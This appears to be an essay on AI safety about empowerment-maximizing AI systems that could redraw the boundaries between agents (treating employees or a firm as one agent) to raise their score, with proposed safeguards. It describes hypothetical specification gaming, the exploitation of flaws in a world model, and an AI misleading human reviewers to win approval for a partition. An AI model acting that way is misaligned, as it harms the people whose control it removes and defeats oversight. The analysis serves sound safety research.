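Suppose an AI identifies agents with a program that groups variables that share information, like the program that counted separate solar panels as one agent. The AI can help the four employees by installing a second switch and a second light for each. Everyone then has 2 bits, and P rises from −1 to 0. Or it can remind them all at the same times each day, so that they flick their switches together. The program then finds one agent with a single two-position actuator and 1 bit, so P is 1. The AI sends the reminders because they give the higher P, even though its code doesn't mention boundaries and nobody asked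 it to merge the employees.

Heitzig and Potham give a general warning that also applies to boundaries between agents. Faults in how the world model is trained, how finely it divides the world, and which goals it treats as possible could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and so lead to wishful thinking, especially about how people behave. Their 2025 version traced such faults only to the training process, and the 2026 version added the level of detail and the choice of goals. They ask for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the system fail. They also note that a model used for decisions will sometimes change what it predicts. For example, a manager who learns that the AI treats a team as one agent may start to send everything through the team's leader, which makes the prediction come true.

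Their robot takes higher-scoring actions more often rather than always taking the highest-scoring one, partly as a precaution against errors in the model. This reduces the effect of small errors more than large ones. If only the next state matters and the parameters for time and uncertainty are 1, an action whose P is 1 bit higher is 2^β times as likely, where β sets how strongly the robot maximizes. With β = 5, the setting in their grid test, the robot would choose the reminders 32 times as often as the extra switches.

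Fairness researchers have already found an unintended version of gerrymandering. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that approves every black man and white woman and rejects every black woman and white man. In a population split evenly by race and sex, it looks fair on each attribute because it approves half of the men, half of the women, half of the black people and half of the white people. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data, though nobody was trying to hide anything. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later tests in which common fairness algorithms often met their constraints for single attributes but broke them for combinations. An AI that scores a firm as one unit can fail in the same way, giving every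 unit it counts a good score while three of the people inside have nothing left.

Work on learned world models shows how optimization finds such gaps. *RENEW* (2026) describes model exploitation, in which a policy trained inside an imperfect model discovers transitions the model gets wrong and earns high returns from them that it wouldn't earn in the real environment. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives a small example, in which a language model stood in for a text adventure game. When the player tried to dance in a closet, the model replied that dancing was impossible there, but also that the score had gone up by ten points. The player concluded that silly actions earn points and decided to sing.

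*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of available policies is large, unless the model ranks every policy correctly or gives them all the same value. Exploitation needn't be severe in practice. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a simulated two-jointed pendulum had to swing itself upright, and the model's predicted returns differed little from the returns the policy got, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. This is probably because the system planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

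Anyone who played the real game could discover that the model was wrong about the ten points. But an AI that counts the firm instead of its staff makes no wrong prediction about any light, so comparing its predictions with what happens will not expose the change. The evidence on model exploitation supports the claim that optimizers find and use whatever slack a model has, but the usual remedy, a more accurate model, doesn't remove the freedom to choose where the boundaries go.

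A limited search found no experiment in which a trained system shifted the boundaries between agents to raise its score. Two results come close. In another run from *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, the language model began by describing what the player saw and ended by issuing the player's next command, so its output mixed the environment with the agent. This error accumulated over a long simulation, and the score did not reward it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* shows that leaving a bystander out of the score changes what a trained assistant does, but the researchers fixed the agents in advance, so no boundary could move. The risk that a system would shift boundaries is so far inferred from the formulas and from how optimizers exploit other kinds of slack.

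### Fixing the units in advance

The most direct safeguard is to fix the boundaries between agents before the AI optimizes anything and to prevent it from changing them. Electoral reformers propose similar limits on map-makers. In *Lattice Studies of Gerrymandering Strategies* (2018), simulated map-makers divided a grid of voters into mostly connected districts of equal population and gained a clear advantage for their own party. Their districts typically failed a test of compactness, which compares a district's area with the length of its border. The study therefore supports legally requiring districts to be compact, a rule that doesn't depend on who wins.

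A comparable rule for an empowerment maximizer would count each living human body as one unit. With the four employees fixed as units and colleagues modelled as random, P is −1 for the switches and −2 for the 32-position dial, so the AI installs the switches. It also has no reason to send the reminders, since four people who act together are still four units.

Fixing the list of people isn't enough, however. If each employee's desk also has a light on a timer, an AI that may not change the list could still count each timer among that employee's actuators, which would raise P from −1 to 0. The designers therefore also have to fix everyone's actions and observations, and how the AI models colleagues. If it may treat colleagues' numbers as known, P for the 32-position dial is 3 and the AI installs the dial. Even the three-position dial then scores about −0.42, which is higher than the switches'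 score.

The main drawback of a fixed list of persons is that it leads the AI to undervalue what people can do only together. Such an AI would still count almost no loss if 33 of 99 voters who act as a bloc lost their votes, and it would still remove the second key from the safe. Someone also has to update the list when people join, leave or are born. If the AI's actions influence those updates, it can again affect which units it counts.

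Designers might prefer to let a program propose the units, and could train it without any signal about the consequences of its proposals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes a similar argument for a system that only makes predictions. Dangerous predictors are a tiny fraction of all possible predictors, and training that ignores consequences does not steer towards them. Training the program this way would remove the pressure towards convenient partitions. But the argument applies to harms that require many coordinated departures from the correct predictions, and a program could merge two colleagues into one agent through a single chance error. The argument also assumes that there is a correct answer to approximate, and there may be none when the choice is between treating a firm as one agent and treating its staff as separate agents.

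### Acting only when every partition agrees

An AI could take an action only if no alternative gives a higher P under any partition. This rule blocks some of the worst outcomes. For example, moving all four switches to the boss's desk lowers P under fourteen of the fifteen partitions and leaves it unchanged under the one that counts the firm as a unit. If the desk also had room for a fifth light, the move would raise P under that partition, but the rule would still block it because P would fall under the other fourteen.

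Clear improvements are allowed. If one employee's switch is broken, repairing it gives 1 more bit to whatever unit that employee belongs to, so the repair scores higher under every partition.

The AI would do nothing, though, if the choice were between the switches and the 32-position dial. Fourteen partitions favour the switches, but the one that favours the dial is enough to block the decision. If the employees had neither device, they would be left without one. Under this rule, doing nothing counts as safe, which fails people who have little control to begin with, even if it suits a firm that already works well.

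Two partitions will also usually disagree about how to rank some policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* restates a theorem of Skalse and colleagues about two reward functions in the same environment. If the available policies include all small variations on some policy, and neither function gives every policy the same value, then the two functions either rank all policies identically or rank some pair in opposite orders. The theorem applies here because two partitions that assign a fixed score to every state are two such reward functions. They can agree fully over a short list of policies, and designers could restrict the AI to such a list, but people would lose whatever help the excluded policies would have provided.

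The AI would also have to check each choice separately. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs a task in which replacing a first action with a third is an improvement in every plausible world, while replacing it with a second looks like an improvement in the learned model but is a loss in reality. Proving that one replacement is safe therefore doesn't show that the other is. For ten employees, each check would cover 115,975 partitions. Someone would also have to decide which partitions count as plausible, because a single absurd one, such as one that includes the landlord's timer in a unit, could rule out every replacement.

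### Averaging over partitions

Averaging over the partitions avoids the deadlock, because no single partition can block a choice. With equal weights on the fifteen partitions and colleagues modelled as random, the average total is 4 bits for the switches and a third of a bit for the 32-position dial, so the AI installs the switches. It would choose the dial only if the dial had more than 2⁶⁰ positions.

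But averaging doesn't correct double counting. If the AI treats colleagues' numbers as known, the three-position dial averages about 3.91 bits, slightly less than the switches. A four-position dial averages about 4.93 bits, more than the switches, although it would reduce the employees' possible joint outcomes from sixteen to four.

Averaging P over partitions can undo its protection against concentrated control. When the AI counts each person separately, no number of extra lights makes it move all the switches to the boss's desk. The average of P over the fifteen partitions is about 0.45 when each employee has a switch. If the boss controls everything, the average keeps rising with the number of lights, because P has no upper limit under the partition that counts the firm as one unit. That partition has only one-fifteenth of the weight, but at fifteen lights it raises the average to about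 0.49, and the AI moves the switches.

A simple repair is for the AI to average the sums inside the logarithm instead of P itself. A lower sum is better, and the firm's partition can then improve the average by only a small, limited amount. Separate switches give an average sum of about 0.90, while the boss's desk never gets below 1.47, however many lights it has.

The designers still have to choose the weights, and even equal weights, which seem neutral, depend on what the AI is dividing up. Listing the landlord as a fifth person raises the number of partitions from 15 to 52 and changes the share of the weight on any particular grouping of the employees. For the 32-position dial, with colleagues modelled as random, the total would favour the dial only if the designers put more than 80% of the weight on the firm, so modest errors in the weights wouldn't change the result. They would matter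 more for the three-position dial, where the average is already close.

### Scoring every group

P could instead cover all fifteen groups that the four employees can form, as Heitzig and Potham propose in their footnote. Nobody then has to choose a partition, and the AI can't gain by regrouping them.

This does well on the test cases. With colleagues modelled as random, the switches score about −2.02 and the 32-position dial about −3.81. If the AI treats colleagues' numbers as known, it rejects the three-position dial, which scores about −2.32, whereas an AI that counts only persons would install it. Moving the switches to the boss's desk never improves the score, because the seven groups without the boss would have no control. The 32-position dial still beats the switches when the AI treats colleagues' numbers as known, which is reasonable if the employees can coordinate but dangerous if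 the AI only assumes they can.

The safeguard still needs a fixed list of people. If the AI records two of the employees as one person with 2 bits, seven groups remain and P rises from −2.02 to about −0.86.

The other drawback is the number of groups, since twenty people already form more than a million. Kearns and colleagues faced the same problem, because d protected attributes define 2^d groups. They prove that checking a classifier for unfairness to any group in a rich family is as hard as a learning problem that has no efficient solution in the worst case. Ordinary learning methods still handled the check on a dataset with 18 protected attributes. This is encouraging for an AI that has to find the group it is harming most, although computing a group's empowerment is much harder than counting a classifier's errors.

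Kearns and colleagues also explain why a classifier shouldn't be required to be fair to every possible group. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassified, even though nobody would have had reason to single out that set beforehand. They limit the groups to those that simple rules can define. An empowerment maximizer could likewise score only households, teams, firms and electorates, which would make the computation manageable. But someone would have to choose which kinds of group to include, and leaving out tenants' associations, for instance, would again favour the landlord.

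### Showing the partition to people

The remaining safeguard is to have people approve the partition. Reviewers need to know which decisions would change under a different partition, because a list such as "one unit: the firm" looks harmless by itself. For the firm, the AI could report that it recommends the dial only if it counts all four employees as a single agent, and that the other fourteen partitions favour the switches. A person can judge that in a minute. With ten employees there are too many partitions to read through, but the AI could search for the simplest one that reverses its recommendation and show it to the reviewers. The search might miss one, and it would be better run by an independent program than by the AI, whose score is at stake.

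The choice of reviewers matters a great deal. A boss who reviews the partition has an interest in the answer, like a legislator who draws the map of their own district. The four employees have an interest too, but they are the ones who stand to lose their switches. People whom the model treats as part of the environment, such as a manager's colleagues or a user's neighbours, are the least likely to get a say, because they aren't on the list the AI submits.

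Reviewers can also be wrong about each other, and the AI may have a reason to keep them wrong. Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might lead people to hold false beliefs about how others will behave when true beliefs would lower what everyone can attain. They propose a penalty on the gap between what people believe and what the robot predicts. Without a penalty like this, an AI that scores the firm as one unit could win approval for the dial by assuring each employee that the others will cooperate. The employees would find out whether that was true only after the switches were gone.
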